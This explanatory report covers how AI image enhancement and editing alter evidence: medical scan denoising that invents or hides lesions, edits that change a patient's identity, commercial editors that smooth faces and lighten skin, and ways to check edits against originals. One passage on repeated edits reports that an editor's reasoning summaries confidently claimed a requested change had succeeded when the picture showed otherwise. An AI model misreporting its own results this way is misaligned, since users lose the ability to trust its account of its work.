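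These results deserve some caution. *The Color-Clinical Decoupling* (Kang, 2025), an earlier version of the analysis, used the same group of people but reported a reliability of only 0.40 for the skin angle and concluded that standard colour correction was not enough for clinical measurements. The revised analysis nearly reversed that conclusion. Kang and Kim also studied only healthy skin, in people from one country, and had no second group to test the formulas on.

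Colour correction is safer than generative editing because it applies a fixed formula, which cannot add invented skin. It still requires an accurate recording of the colour chart or reference device. If a generative editor redrew a photo containing a chart, it could reproduce the chart's familiar colours while changing the wound beside it, and the correct-looking chart would falsely reassure anyone checking the photo.

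### Generative editing of clinical photographs

*Generative Adversarial Networks in Dermatology*, a narrative review, suggests using generative models to repair blurred, pixelated or badly lit photos of patients so that doctors can make better remote diagnoses. It also suggests using them to correct differences in lighting and skin tone between visits. These edits could spare some patients another appointment. But when software sharpens a blurred photo of a mole, the ragged or smooth edge it produces is a guess, and the doctor needs to know what the mole's edge actually looks like.

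In one experiment, a diffusion model convincingly removed lesions from most of the photographs it was given. *Controllable Generation of Diverse Dermatological Imagery for Fair and Efficient Malignancy Classification*, published in July 2026, describes a method for producing pictures of healthy skin to train diagnostic software. The researchers marked the lesions in 334 photographs and had the model fill the marked areas, with a prompt for "healthy, smooth, normal human skin". Human reviewers kept 309 of the results and discarded about 7% because of visible faults.

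The goal of this experiment was to erase lesions, and the reviewers judged only whether the new skin looked acceptable. It shows that a lesion can be erased without leaving an obvious trace, but not how often an editor would remove one from a photo that a patient only wanted to brighten.

Gentler enhancement can cause the opposite error. *Trial of novel image-enhancement software to assist medical students* tested software that emphasises signs of melanoma in magnified skin images without altering their basic colours or structures. In one example, enhancement made the pigment of a harmless brown spot look more striking, which could lead a student to suspect cancer.

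No published study appears to have measured how often general-purpose editors erase disease from real clinical photographs. Evidence on before-and-after pictures is also lacking. Ilyosbekov tested previews of cosmetic surgery but had no photographs of actual results to compare them with. There also appears to be no documented case of a patient being harmed because a phone or an AI editor altered a clinical photo. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because someone would have to compare a photo of a rash, for example, with the patient's skin before the rash faded.

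### What hospitals gain from AI-enhanced scans

Hospitals have strong reasons to use AI on scans. AI could shorten MRI scans and reduce both the radiation in CT scans and the dose of radioactive tracer in nuclear medicine, according to *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026). It may also help doctors read images faster.

In nuclear medicine scans such as PET and SPECT, staff inject the patient with a radioactive tracer, and detectors count the photons from each part of the body. The random variation in a count is about the square root of the count. If detectors count 10,000 photons from one area, the variation is about 100, or 1%. With a quarter of the dose, they count about 2,500 and the variation is about 50, or 2%, which makes the image grainier. Denoising software is designed to remove this extra graininess so that a patient can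 receive less tracer or spend less time in the scanner.

Denoising networks can make measurements from scans much more accurate. *Deep learning-based multi-frequency denoising for myocardial perfusion SPECT* tested several networks on heart scans from 50 patients. These scans show how well blood reaches the heart muscle, and an area with poor supply is called a perfusion defect. With a tenth of the usual data, the average error in the measured size of the defect was 9.84% of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. A conventional filter reduced the error to 7.77%, and the best network to 1.91%. Defect size is a far more useful measure than smoothness because it bears directly on the diagnosis.

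Even when average measurements are accurate, doctors may not find more disease. The same paper cites an experiment by Pretorius and colleagues in which a different denoising network did not significantly improve defect detection over ordinary smoothing at either a quarter or an eighth of the normal dose.

Denoising works less well at very low doses. Aghakhan Olia, Kamali-Asl and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning–based denoising of low-dose SPECT myocardial perfusion images*, simulated lower doses by randomly discarding photons from real heart scans. They trained a network on 295 patients and tested it on 35 others. A specialist found the denoised scans clinically acceptable for all 35 patients at half the dose, 28 (80%) at a quarter and only 4 (11%) at an eighth. The researchers concluded that below a quarter of the dose, too little signal remained to recover.

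### An invented lesion and a hidden defect

Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, collected examples of AI errors in nuclear medicine. In one, a diffusion model used to denoise a PET scan added lesions that were absent from the reference scan. The model produced clearer anatomy than another denoising network but also more false content. The perception-distortion trade-off predicts this result, although a single example can't confirm it.

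The 2025 version illustrated the opposite error with a heart scan from Aghakhan Olia's study. According to the caption, denoising generated "false negative perfusion", meaning that it made an area of the heart with poor blood supply look normal. The network's training helps explain how this could happen. Aghakhan Olia and colleagues gave squared error 100 times the weight of realism. This favours an average of the possible pictures, and averaging can fade a faint defect, as it faded the scratch on the blurred car door.

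The journal version, *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (2026), no longer includes that scan. It shows a false positive in a different denoised heart scan, and its false-negative example comes from attenuation correction, which compensates for radiation absorbed by the body. AI can make this correction without a separate CT scan, which spares the patient some radiation. So the evidence that denoising hid a perfusion defect is one picture in a preliminary version, while the published paper supports the broader claim that AI processing can hide such a defect.

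The journal version also defines hallucination narrowly, as a plausible abnormality or artifact that AI has fabricated. It calls the omission of a real lesion an "illusion" and excludes it. The false-negative heart scan doesn't fit neatly into either category. A perfusion defect is an area with too little tracer, so software hides it by adding tracer signal that the patient's heart did not produce. The software fabricates signal and removes a real defect in the same pixels, as an image editor does when it draws fresh metal over a dent.

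Xia and colleagues chose these pictures to illustrate the problem and don't estimate how often it occurs. They recommend setting a minimum dose for AI denoising based on the risk of false content. Aghakhan Olia's results suggest that this minimum could be around a quarter of the normal dose for that scanner and network, but other systems would need their own tests.

### Why a smoother scan contains no more information

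Delfino and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but write in a personal capacity, emphasise that AI cannot add information about the individual patient. A network learns from its training scans what livers generally look like, but its only information about a particular patient's liver comes from the new scan.

Information theory makes the point exact. Let D be the patient's disease, X the data from the scanner and Y the enhanced picture. If the software produces Y from X and its training alone, then

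I(D; Y) ≤ I(D; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Granstedt and colleagues refer to this rule, the data processing inequality, in their discussion of medical AI. If two patients produce identical scanner data but only one has a small tumour, the software can no more tell them apart than it could the car doors with identical smears.

Enhancement can still be useful despite the inequality, because a radiologist can't extract everything that the data contain, and noise may hide a lesion that a cleaner picture would reveal. Granstedt and colleagues accept that processing can improve human performance in this way. Testing whether a particular program helps requires counting the lesions that readers find.

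Delfino and colleagues describe a study by Jensen and others in which three readers looked for cancer that had spread to the liver, using ordinary CT scans at the standard dose and AI-processed scans at a reduced dose. The readers gave the AI-processed scans a higher average quality score, 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.4, and the signal in the lesions was also stronger relative to the noise. But they found only 136 of the 161 lesions on those scans, compared with 159 on the ordinary ones.

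The lower dose may account for some or all of the missed lesions. Isolating the effect of AI would have required a third set of pictures, taken at the reduced dose but without AI processing. Even so, a hospital that chose the method whose pictures radiologists thought looked better would have chosen the one with which they missed more cancer.

Another example in the same paper shows that common accuracy scores can also fail. Researchers added an artificial lesion to a brain MRI and reconstructed the picture from a quarter and then an eighth of the usual data. The lesion was visible with both conventional and AI processing when they used a quarter of the data, but disappeared from both pictures when they used an eighth. The conventional picture was then visibly poor, so a radiologist would have known not to trust it, but the AI picture still looked usable. The AI picture also had a lower average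 pixel error than the conventional picture made from a quarter of the data, which still showed the lesion.

A small lesion has little effect on such a score. Suppose a picture has 320 by 320 pixels, and a lesion of 10 by 10 pixels is 40 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. Removing only the lesion gives a root-mean-square error of 1.25. A picture that keeps the lesion but is wrong by 5 levels everywhere has an error of 5, so it scores four times worse than the picture without the lesion.

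AI processing has also produced false findings in a real patient. Delfino and colleagues cite a 30-year-old man whose hip MRI, reconstructed with neural networks, appeared to show cartilage damage he did not have. They mention no treatment resulting from the error. Granstedt and colleagues describe a similar CT example in which software that increased the resolution of an abdominal scan added two loops of bowel. The loops looked normal, and only comparison with the full-quality scan revealed that they were false. Researchers have automated part of this comparison with tests for invented detail, such as sFRC.

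Conventional processing also makes mistakes, but radiologists can often recognise its streaks and blurring. A radiologist who suspects that a smoothing filter has blurred a lesion can switch the filter off. Hospitals using AI could preserve that option by keeping a conventional image made from the same data, although an image from a very low-dose scan may be too noisy to settle the question.

US approval doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested a program for a particular diagnosis. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology. Delfino and colleagues explain that many imaging devices are approved for very general uses, based on laboratory tests and overall ratings of image quality. Testing every possible diagnosis would be impractical, so they recommend that doctors find out when a picture has been processed by AI and consider whether it suits the clinical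 question. Given the liver results, a hospital that plans to lower the dose should at least test whether the lesions it most needs to find can still be detected.

### Retinal scans that became another person's eye

Denoising aims to recover the original scene. Medical researchers also use editors to show how a patient's scan might look if the disease progressed. These edits should change the signs of disease but leave the patient's anatomy recognisable. *When the Edit Changes the Patient* (Posada, Karbole and colleagues, 2026) tests whether editors do this.

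The researchers used 43,165 scans of 6,157 eyes from people with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The scans show a cross-section of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The thickness of its layers and the position of its blood vessels help identify an individual eye. Most people had several scans over a period of up to seven years, so the researchers could compare an edited scan with a real later scan of the same eye.

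Posada and colleagues tested three editing methods built on the same medical image generator. Each method had a setting that controlled how much the edited image could differ from the source image.

SDEdit partly covers the source image with noise and then removes the noise, guided by a new text description. Its strength setting ranged from 0.2 to 1.0. In the simplified formula from the first section, a strength of 0.6 means starting from a blend of 40% source and 60% noise, while a strength of 1.0 leaves essentially nothing of the source.

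Prompt-to-Prompt first finds a sequence of denoising steps that reproduces the source image. It then repeats the process with a new description while reusing some of the internal maps that link words to parts of the picture. The researchers varied the share of steps that reused these maps from 80% to none.

They trained InstructPix2Pix further on pairs of real scans of the same eye taken at different times. They varied how strongly the source scan and the text each guided the result.

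The researchers then used two classifiers to check the edited scans. The first predicted whether two scans showed the same eye, and scored 0.97 out of 1. The researchers counted only cases in which it had correctly matched two real scans of that eye, so that its mistakes would not be counted as editing errors. The second predicted the patient's sex from the scan. It scored only 0.71, but a changed prediction was still some evidence that the edit had altered more than the disease.

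With all three methods, stronger edits preserved less of the eye's identity and fewer of the signals linked to sex. SDEdit lost the most. When the researchers chose its settings only for realism and success at the requested edit, the results looked like good scans but often no longer matched the patient. When they also considered identity, they chose a weaker edit, with little loss of realism or editing success. The same was true of Prompt-to-Prompt.

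Four clinically trained readers confirmed the pattern. Each looked at 240 pairs of scans without knowing which method had produced them. Sixty pairs contained only real scans, and each of the three editing methods supplied another 60. Half of the pairs in each group showed the same eye. With the version of SDEdit chosen for realism and editing success, readers judged more often than not that the edited scan showed a different eye. With the other two methods, they did about as well as with real pairs.

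The study measured editing success less reliably than identity. The classifier that judged the stage of the disease scored 0.57, and only 26% of the test cases involved a real change of stage. The evidence that the weaker edits showed the correct disease is therefore less certain than the evidence that they preserved the eye's identity. The study also didn't count lesions that editing had removed. But an editor that changes the thickness of a retinal layer without being asked has altered something that an eye doctor may need to measure.

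InstructPix2Pix preserved identity best. This is mildly encouraging because commercial editors also learn from before-and-after pairs, but the pairs in this study were real scans of the same eye, while general training sets often use AI-made "after" pictures. Hospitals could supply more real pairs from patients' repeat scans, but Posada and colleagues note that such data are scarce in medical imaging.

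## Controlled experiments: how much editors change without being asked

The retinal researchers could adjust their editors' settings, but most people use a commercial service that accepts only a picture and a written request. Researchers can still test such a service by choosing the pictures and requests in advance and comparing every output with its source. Because they count successful edits as well as failures, they can measure how much an editor changes beyond what was requested.

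### Five commercial editors and a ban on beautification

Ilyosbekov's study of cosmetic-surgery previews is the most direct test of beautification in current commercial editors. It covered two versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 (the high-quality Sunburst and the faster Flare), Google's Nano Banana 2.1, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3.

A face generator created eight synthetic people. Sunburst made two test pictures of each, one with a looser jaw and neck and one with a type of nose that surgeons often reshape. The editors had to tighten the jaw and neck in the first picture, as a facelift would, and correct the nose in the second.

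Every request also included instructions to leave the rest of the face alone, avoid beauty filters, skin smoothing, airbrushing and wrinkle removal, and keep skin tone, exposure and lighting identical. Few ordinary users would write such explicit instructions. In the published examples, editors asked to change only the jaw and neck still smoothed foreheads and removed wrinkles around the eyes.

These instructions were not enough, but Ilyosbekov did not run the same requests without them, so the experiment can't show how much they helped.

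To measure the changes, Ilyosbekov compared two zones of each face. The target zone was the part named in the request, and the protected zone was the forehead, eyebrows and eyes. A program aligned each output with its source and calculated the average colour difference ΔE in both zones. The share of the change that landed in the right place is then

loc = ΔE_target / (ΔE_target + ΔE_off)

A value of 1 means all the measured change was in the target zone, and 0.5 means both zones changed equally. The table gives median results for edits controlled only by written instructions.

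| Editor | Facelift: change in target | Facelift: loc | Nose: change in target | Nose: loc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst | 6.8 | 0.617 | 8.5 | 0.734 |
| GPT Image 2.6 Flare | 6.3 | 0.606 | 8.2 | 0.734 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 5.0 | 0.604 | 8.4 | 0.733 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 3.8 | 0.537 | 6.9 | 0.673 |
| FLUX 3 | 0.9 | 1.000 | 7.3 | 0.991 |

Nano Banana's facelift figures imply a change of about 3.3 in the protected zone, so the forehead and eyes changed almost as much as the jaw and neck.

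FLUX 3 mostly returned the source picture when asked for a facelift, as its target change of 0.9 shows. Its ratio looks perfect because an editor that does nothing causes no off-target change, so the ratio means little without the target figure. FLUX 3 did better on the nose, which it changed about as much as the other editors did while leaving the protected zone nearly untouched. It could still have altered the mouth, hair or background, which were outside the protected zone.

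Ilyosbekov attempted 162 edits and could score 151. The face detector failed on one of the nose pictures, which ruled out all ten edits of that picture, and on one other output. With written instructions alone, the median ratio was 0.682 and the median change in the protected zone was 3.14. On *PaintBench*'s scale, a colour difference of that size is visible at a glance.

However, erasing a mole would barely change an average over a whole zone. The study shows that editors changed large areas of the face without being asked, but we can't use it to estimate how often they would erase a mole.

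### Pasting the edit back onto the original

Ilyosbekov also tested a masked composite, a way to limit the damage without any access to the editor's internal workings. The editor still redraws the whole picture, but a program then keeps only the requested part and pastes it onto the original. For each pixel,

out = x(1 − w) + e·w

where x is the original, e is the edited picture after alignment, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. On the forehead w is 0, so the original pixel remains. On the jaw w is 1, so the pixel comes from the editor. Near the border the two blend, so an original value of 120 and an edited value of 140 give 130 where w is 0.5.

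The composite reduced the median change in the protected zone from 3.14 to 0.04 and raised the median ratio to 0.989. The median target change fell only slightly, from 6.6 to 6.1. For the same face, request and editor, the median gain in the ratio was 0.315 (uncertainty interval 0.279 to 0.366). Because the composite copies the protected pixels from the original, these results confirm that the program worked but don't measure how the editors behave.

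Such a composite would probably have prevented the damage to the Westbrook drug photograph, because a program could have pasted in only the badge and left every package and label as the camera recorded it. It would not have helped the driver in the garage, because his request covered the entire picture, and when w is 1 everywhere the output is the same as the editor's image.

The composite does not prevent unrequested changes inside the mask. In the facelift test, the mask included the cheeks and chin, so an editor could have removed a scar there along with the loose skin. *DLEBench* (2026), a benchmark for editing small objects, treats this as a separate error called "Over Modification". In its example, an editor asked only to change the colour of a T-shirt turns it into a hoodie.

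Pasting can also create new faults. When an editor narrowed the jaw, the old outline sometimes remained faintly visible beside the new one. In early tests on faces in profile, the program pasted a translucent nose onto the cheek. Ilyosbekov therefore made it skip the pasting when the head was turned too far, which left those outputs unprotected.

The experiment was small. Its main results come from 15 pictures of eight fictional people, made by Sunburst, one of the editors being tested. Each editor produced only one output per condition, so how much the results vary between attempts is unknown. No surgeon judged whether the new jaws and noses were plausible. Real skin, with its scars and moles, could give different results.

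### A million edited faces

Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026), in *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, examined about a million images. They began with 1,066 celebrity photographs from two collections and applied 35 fixed sequences of four requests, such as adding a hat, changing the hair colour or turning the head. Each edit started from the previous output. They tested six editors, all older than those in Ilyosbekov's study.

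A face-recognition program compared each output with reference photographs of the same celebrity. If S₀ is the similarity before editing and S_k the similarity after edit k, the average loss over a sequence is

loss = ¼ Σ (S₀ − S_k) / S₀

with k running from 1 to 4. If similarity was 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% below its starting value after the four edits, the loss would be 25%, although the final picture had lost 40%.

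The average loss was between 22% and 33% for most editors. Qwen-Edit lost 45% on one of the two photo collections, and Flux-Dev lost more than 80% on both. Some of this loss came from the requested changes. A hat hides part of the head, and a turned face matches a frontal photograph less well. Most editors did worst on requests to change the pose. The researchers had also selected photographs that matched a reference picture very closely, so almost any edit would have lowered the score. The losses therefore overestimate unrequested change.

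Counting over-edits isolates unrequested changes better. An AI model listed eight features of each face before and after an edit: hair colour, hairstyle, hair type, beard, moustache, hat, glasses and head position. Nair and colleagues counted an over-edit whenever a feature not named in the request changed. The editors averaged about 25 over-edits per 100 requests, but Flux-Dev raised that average. The other editors made between 14 and 28 per 100.

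Several editors straightened the hair when asked for a bob, which is easy to excuse because many people picture a bob as straight. Three of the editors often turned the hair brown too, which is harder to defend. The count also includes mistakes by the AI model, whose descriptions agreed with those of human annotators about 80% of the time. If the model misread either picture, an unchanged beard could be counted as an over-edit.

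The model did not check for smoother skin or missing moles, so the true number of unrequested changes is higher than the count. Almost all the editors made more over-edits on dark-skinned men and on older people. If they also change marks on the skin more often in these groups, photographs of these people would be less reliable as evidence, but Nair and colleagues did not test this.

### Lighter skin, and prompts meant to prevent it

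*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* found lighter skin in most edited portraits. It used 84 photographs, with one person for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. The researchers ran 20 requests on each photograph in each of three editors with downloadable weights (FLUX.2-dev, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image-Edit), which produced 5,040 portraits. The requests asked for changes such as showing the person as a doctor, a cleaner or a wheelchair user, and none mentioned skin colour.

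Two AI models rated the skin as lighter in 72–75% of the edited portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% of those of East Asian people and 44% of those of White people. If a doctor compared an edited photo with an earlier one, the errors would be largest on darker skin, where colour changes are already harder to see.

Human raters saw less skin lightening than the AI raters did. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin, human ratings of a sample of 500 portraits averaged 3.18 to 3.22, compared with 3.46 to 3.64 for the AI ratings. The human ratings also differed by racial group, so the disparity does not depend on the AI raters alone, but the share of portraits with noticeably lighter skin may be lower than the AI ratings indicate.

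The researchers then tried to prevent changes in apparent race by starting each request with a description of the original person's skin tone, facial structure, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features. They report results only for FLUX.2-dev, the editor that had changed people most. On a scale from 1 (no change) to 5, its race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people.

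The size of this improvement is hard to reconcile with the study's other figures. The reductions for the seven groups average 0.87 points, but FLUX.2-dev's average score before the change was 1.62, so it could fall by no more than 0.62. The reductions may come from a subset of worse cases. An improvement is still plausible, because the description gives the editor information it can use to reproduce the person.

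Other wording had no consistent effect. In *Mi-Ripple*, Chen, Xu and Wang (2026) added instructions about leaf texture to requests for pictures of dense foliage, where OpenAI's editors tended to produce an artificial grainy pattern. The pattern got worse in five of eight matched pairs and better in the other three. Telling the editor what to avoid changed the average by 0.3 percentage points, far less than the variation between repeated runs of the same request.

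A claimant could try mentioning the damage in the request, for example by asking an app to brighten the photo and keep the dent in the door. None of these experiments tested such a request, and it would protect only the marks the claimant had noticed and thought to mention.

### Pictures of objects, animals and places

Benchmarks with more varied pictures also find off-target changes. For *GIE-Bench*, Qian, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,080 requests for 856 photographs in 20 categories, including furniture, buildings, food and vehicles. For each request, they made a mask of the object to be changed, then scored the object and the rest of the picture separately.

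OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 made the requested change in 85% of cases, as judged by an AI model that answered questions about the outputs. OmniGen, the next best of the ten editors, did so in 61%. But outside the mask, GPT-Image-1 scored only 13.4 decibels on the usual measure of pixel accuracy, which corresponds to a typical error of about 55 levels out of 255. OneDiffusion preserved this area best, scoring 26.2 decibels, or an error of about 12 levels. It made the requested change in only 30% of cases, so, like FLUX 3 on the facelift, it may have preserved pictures partly by editing them less.

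GPT-Image-1 also tended to shift objects slightly. Qian and colleagues aligned the pictures before comparing them, but only partially, so some of the measured error may come from these shifts. On a score that compares general content instead of pixels, GPT-Image-1 did almost as well as the second-best editor, because it had mostly redrawn the same kinds of things in the same places. That is good enough for an advertisement, but a crack in a wall can disappear even when the redrawn wall looks much the same overall.

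OpenAI released GPT-Image-1 in April 2025 and has since released several successors. Xu and colleagues still found over-editing in GPT-Image-2 when they tested it on flat shapes in *PaintBench*. They also tested edits to charts, and an editor's score on shapes closely predicted its score on charts (R² = 0.91). Someone who asks an editor to recolour one bar of a chart therefore has reason to check the heights of the others.

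Some off-target changes have nothing to do with beauty. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* (Mun, Nam and colleagues, 2024) studies cases in which words meant for one object altered another. In one case, an editor was asked to turn a yellow pepper into a red pumpkin and a red pepper into a golden apple. It also turned a green pepper, which the request had not mentioned, into a golden pumpkin.

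They traced this to how the editor encodes text. The encoder pads a short request with end markers to a fixed length, and each marker also encodes some of the meaning of every word before it. Because the editor uses these markers to generate the image, "golden" can affect any part of the picture. With four existing methods, the areas that should have stayed the same scored only 11 to 17 decibels.

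The test, called ALE-Bench, contains 3,000 editing tasks covering changes of colour, material and object, but only 20 source pictures. The methods are also older than today's commercial editors, many of which encode text differently. The effects of words that imply tidiness could conceivably spread in the same way, so that a request to "clean up the lighting" also cleans the walls, but nobody seems to have tested that.

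*Rethinking Where to Edit* shows the same editor making a person more attractive without being asked in one example and moving an elephant in another. These are selected illustrations, so they don't show how often the editor makes such changes.

### Restoration fails on faces, hands and text

For their study of restoration, Yin and colleagues chose 354 degraded pictures and ran each through 20 models. Most models did well on animal fur and cartoons but badly on small faces, crowds, hands, feet and text, where most results fell below what the raters considered acceptable. Typical faults were distorted features, malformed hands and unreadable characters. Investigators often need these details, such as the object in Alex Pretti's hand or the characters on a number plate.

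Raters could easily see malformed fingers or letters, but 207 of the 354 pictures came from sources such as old photographs and the internet and had no clean version to compare. Raters could therefore give a good score to a sharp number plate with the wrong characters. This makes the study better evidence of visible errors than of errors that look plausible.

Comparing an editor's output with a clean original can also reveal errors that look convincing. *Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (2025) tested Google's editor on restoration tasks with known correct answers. On one standard set of enlarged photographs, the editor scored more than 4 decibels below the best specialist program, which means at least 2.5 times the squared error. It also altered textures and sometimes extended the picture past its original edges. The perception-distortion trade-off predicts some loss of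 accuracy in a model that aims for natural-looking results, but it doesn't explain the added scenery.

### Damage that builds up over repeated edits

People often edit a picture several times, such as brightening it, cropping it and then adding a label. The first section described how ten requests to change nothing gradually altered photographs. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) extended this to 100 edits in a row with Nano Banana Pro. They asked for an exact copy in most of their tests. The full set contains 28,000 pictures made from 13 originals.

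Visible damage appeared after about 5 to 10 edits, including in areas that no request targeted. Some details disappeared sooner. In one original, a character's eyes contained red, orange, purple and blue. Some copies lost the orange and purple after the second edit, and all the colour gradients disappeared within five edits.

Nano Banana Pro returns a summary of its reasoning with each picture, and these summaries were usually worded with full confidence in the result, even when the edit had plainly failed. In one sequence, Tang and colleagues asked it to add an apple to a table that held seven apples. Three summaries in a row gave the new count as eight, but the picture still showed seven each time.

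All 13 originals were AI-generated, and the researchers excluded realistic human faces, so the results may differ for phone photographs. The damage also varies with the subject. In the *Mi-Ripple* tests, the grainy pattern spread from 0.9% to 23.7% of a mossy scene over four edits, while a face and a beach showed none by the same measure. Each result comes from a single sequence of edits.

*Mi-Ripple* suggests making each new version from an approved original instead of editing the last output. Someone who needs a brighter photo and a labelled photo would make both from the camera's file. This prevents errors from accumulating, but each version can still contain errors from its own edit.

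### Wrong pictures and wrong answers

The experiments so far measured changes in pictures. *Reasoning with Image Generation* (Singhi, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) also recorded what happened when an AI model used the edited picture to answer a factual question. The system first uses an image generator to make a more helpful version of the picture, such as one without the obstruction for counting partly hidden objects, or a floor plan for judging where things stand in a room.

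This often helped. GPT-5's accuracy at tracing dashed lines between numbers and letters rose from 47% to 71%. An edited picture can therefore make the facts in the original easier to see, as the driver hoped a brighter photo would.

The benefit depended on whether the generator made the requested change correctly. Singhi and colleagues checked 120 generated pictures by hand and judged that 75% correctly showed the change. The system's final answer was right in 87% of the cases with a correct picture and 43% of those with an incorrect one. By these figures, the incorrect pictures, a quarter of the sample, accounted for nearly 60% of the wrong answers.

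Bad pictures may not have caused all of those wrong answers, because a confusing room is hard both to draw as a floor plan and to reason about. A second test gives better evidence that bad pictures cause errors. The system generated ten pictures for each request and an AI model chose the most faithful one, with the rest of the procedure unchanged. Accuracy on questions about rooms rose from 53% to 59% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 42% to 48% with Qwen 3.5.

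Unlike this system, a claims handler does not have the original picture to compare with the edited one. No comparable experiment seems to have measured how edited photographs affect the decisions of claims handlers, doctors or jurors.

### The missing test on damaged property

No published experiment appears to have measured how often general-purpose editors erase damage from photographs of cars, rooms or goods when asked for a different edit. Several studies have measured something similar.

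*V-CAPE* (2026) tests whether product photographs from online shops still match the product after editing. These photographs normally show items in perfect condition, so there is little damage for an editor to remove. *Roomify* (2026) describes a system that redraws real rooms in new styles for virtual reality. Its image generator turned rectangular tables into round ones, changed the proportions of wardrobes and rotated chairs. In a later pilot, Nano Banana Pro made far fewer such errors than GPT-Image-1, the model used in the main studies. But the researchers had asked for a new style, and they did not track stains or cracks.

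Two other projects involve damaged cars but don't test whether editors make unrequested changes. *RealityBench* (2026) places simulated dents, scratches and rust on virtual cars and tests whether an AI model can document them properly. *NoHumansRequired* (2025), a collection of training examples for editors, includes a request to smooth out and paint over deep scratches on a car door, so an editor that erases them is doing what the user asked.

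A proper test could use the photographs from *Small Dents, Big Impact* (2025), which provides 2,241 iPhone photos of small dents in car doors, bumpers and other panels, some taken in private garages. A researcher could ask each editor to brighten every photo, then have people who don't know how each version was made mark the dents they can see. Brightening the same photos with an ordinary exposure slider would show how many dents become hard to see from brightening alone. Editing photos of undamaged panels the same way would show how often the editors add dents.

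Even a rare failure would be measurable. If an editor erased 1% of dents, it would remove about 22 from the full set. If it erased none in 299 independent edits, the researcher could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. That limit would apply only to similar dents, requests and versions of the editor. Photographs of rooms would need a separate test, because a faint damp patch on a wall has no hard edge and an editor may erase it more readily than a dent.

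## Checking an edited picture against its original

In the proposed test on dented cars, people would look for every dent themselves. That is feasible for a few thousand photographs, but a large insurer receives far more. An insurer with both the original and the edited file can leave much of the comparison to software. This reference-based check has four steps: align the two pictures, exclude the change the user requested, map the remaining differences, and decide which of them alter a fact.

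### From two pictures to a list of differences

The two pictures need to be aligned before they are subtracted, because editors often shift or resize a picture slightly. Suppose the letters on a number plate have a grey value of 30 and the plate around them 220. If the editor moves the plate by one pixel, subtraction gives a difference of 190 along the edges of the letters, more than nine times the contrast of the dent in the garage photo. Software can find the shift, rotation and scaling that best match the two pictures. It should not bend the picture freely, because that could return a changed outline to its old shape and hide the change.

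The requested change is easy to discount if it covers a small, known area. For the Westbrook badge, software would set aside the pixels under the badge (the mask) and examine the rest, and a person would look for unrequested changes inside the mask. If nobody recorded a mask, software has to estimate one. Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, subtracted the source from the edited picture and treated the largest connected area of difference as the edited region. This was good enough for their experiment, but it would be risky with evidence. If an editor adds a small vase as requested and also repaints the wall, the wall is the largest area of difference, so the software would treat it as the requested edit and leave it out of the check.

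A request to brighten affects the whole picture, so the checking software has to estimate a rule for how much brighter each pixel should be. In the garage photo, most of the picture became about 40 levels brighter, but the dent rose by 60, from 90 to 150. Subtracting the expected 40 leaves an unexplained difference of 20 in the shape of the dent. The rule must be simple for the check to detect this. If the software could fit a separate output for every input value, and only the dent had a value of 90, the rule would turn 90 into 150 and leave no difference at the dent.

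The map of remaining differences will never be blank, because compression alone can change pixels by about 7 levels. Software can reduce this noise by grouping neighbouring pixels that changed in the same direction. A difference of 20 levels across a whole dent would stand out, but a hairline scratch 5 levels darker than the paint could be lost among the compression errors. One method of merging an edit with its original produces a similar map as a by-product.

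The size of a difference is a poor guide to its importance. In a listing photo, a new sky may be the largest change but matter little to a buyer. An altered digit in a serial number can matter more, even though it covers only a few dozen pixels. Software can sort the differences, but someone who knows what the picture is supposed to prove has to judge which ones are important.

### Why whole-picture scores miss a scratch

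Researchers often skip the map and calculate one score for the whole picture. The most common is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the decibel measure used in earlier sections:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between matching pixels. Suppose a scratch fills a square of 20 by 20 pixels in a picture of 1024 by 1024, and differs from the paint by 60 grey levels. An editor erases the scratch and leaves every other pixel untouched. The squared error is 60², or 3,600, at 400 pixels and zero elsewhere, so

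MSE = (400 × 3,600) / 1,048,576 ≈ 1.37

and the PSNR is about 47 decibels, which normally indicates an almost perfect copy.

A real edit would score much lower because the editor's encoder and decoder alter the picture even when nobody edits it. With FLUX.1 Kontext, an unedited picture scores only 31.1 decibels after passing through them. Erasing the scratch as well would lower the score by about 0.1 decibels, far less than the normal variation from one photograph to another.

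The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small overlapping windows, then averages the results. Identical pictures score 1. With the usual 11-by-11-pixel windows, the scratch touches about 900 of roughly a million windows. Even if all 900 scored zero, the average would be 0.999.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) runs both pictures through a neural network trained to recognise objects and compares the network's internal responses, which are weighted to match people's judgements of how similar two pictures look. It is useful for comparing compression methods because it gives little weight to changes that viewers hardly notice. But a claims handler may need just such a faint mark. LPIPS also averages over the picture, much as the colour-change ratio from the cosmetic-surgery experiment averages over zones of the face.

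### Scoring small patches

Dividing the picture into patches prevents the unchanged area from hiding the scratch. In a patch of 64 by 64 pixels that contains the whole scratch, the mean squared error is about 352 and the PSNR falls to 22.7 decibels. The other 255 patches match the original exactly, so a check that reports the worst patch would find the scratch. The patches should overlap, because otherwise a scratch split evenly among four of them would leave each at 28.7 decibels, which is much harder to notice.

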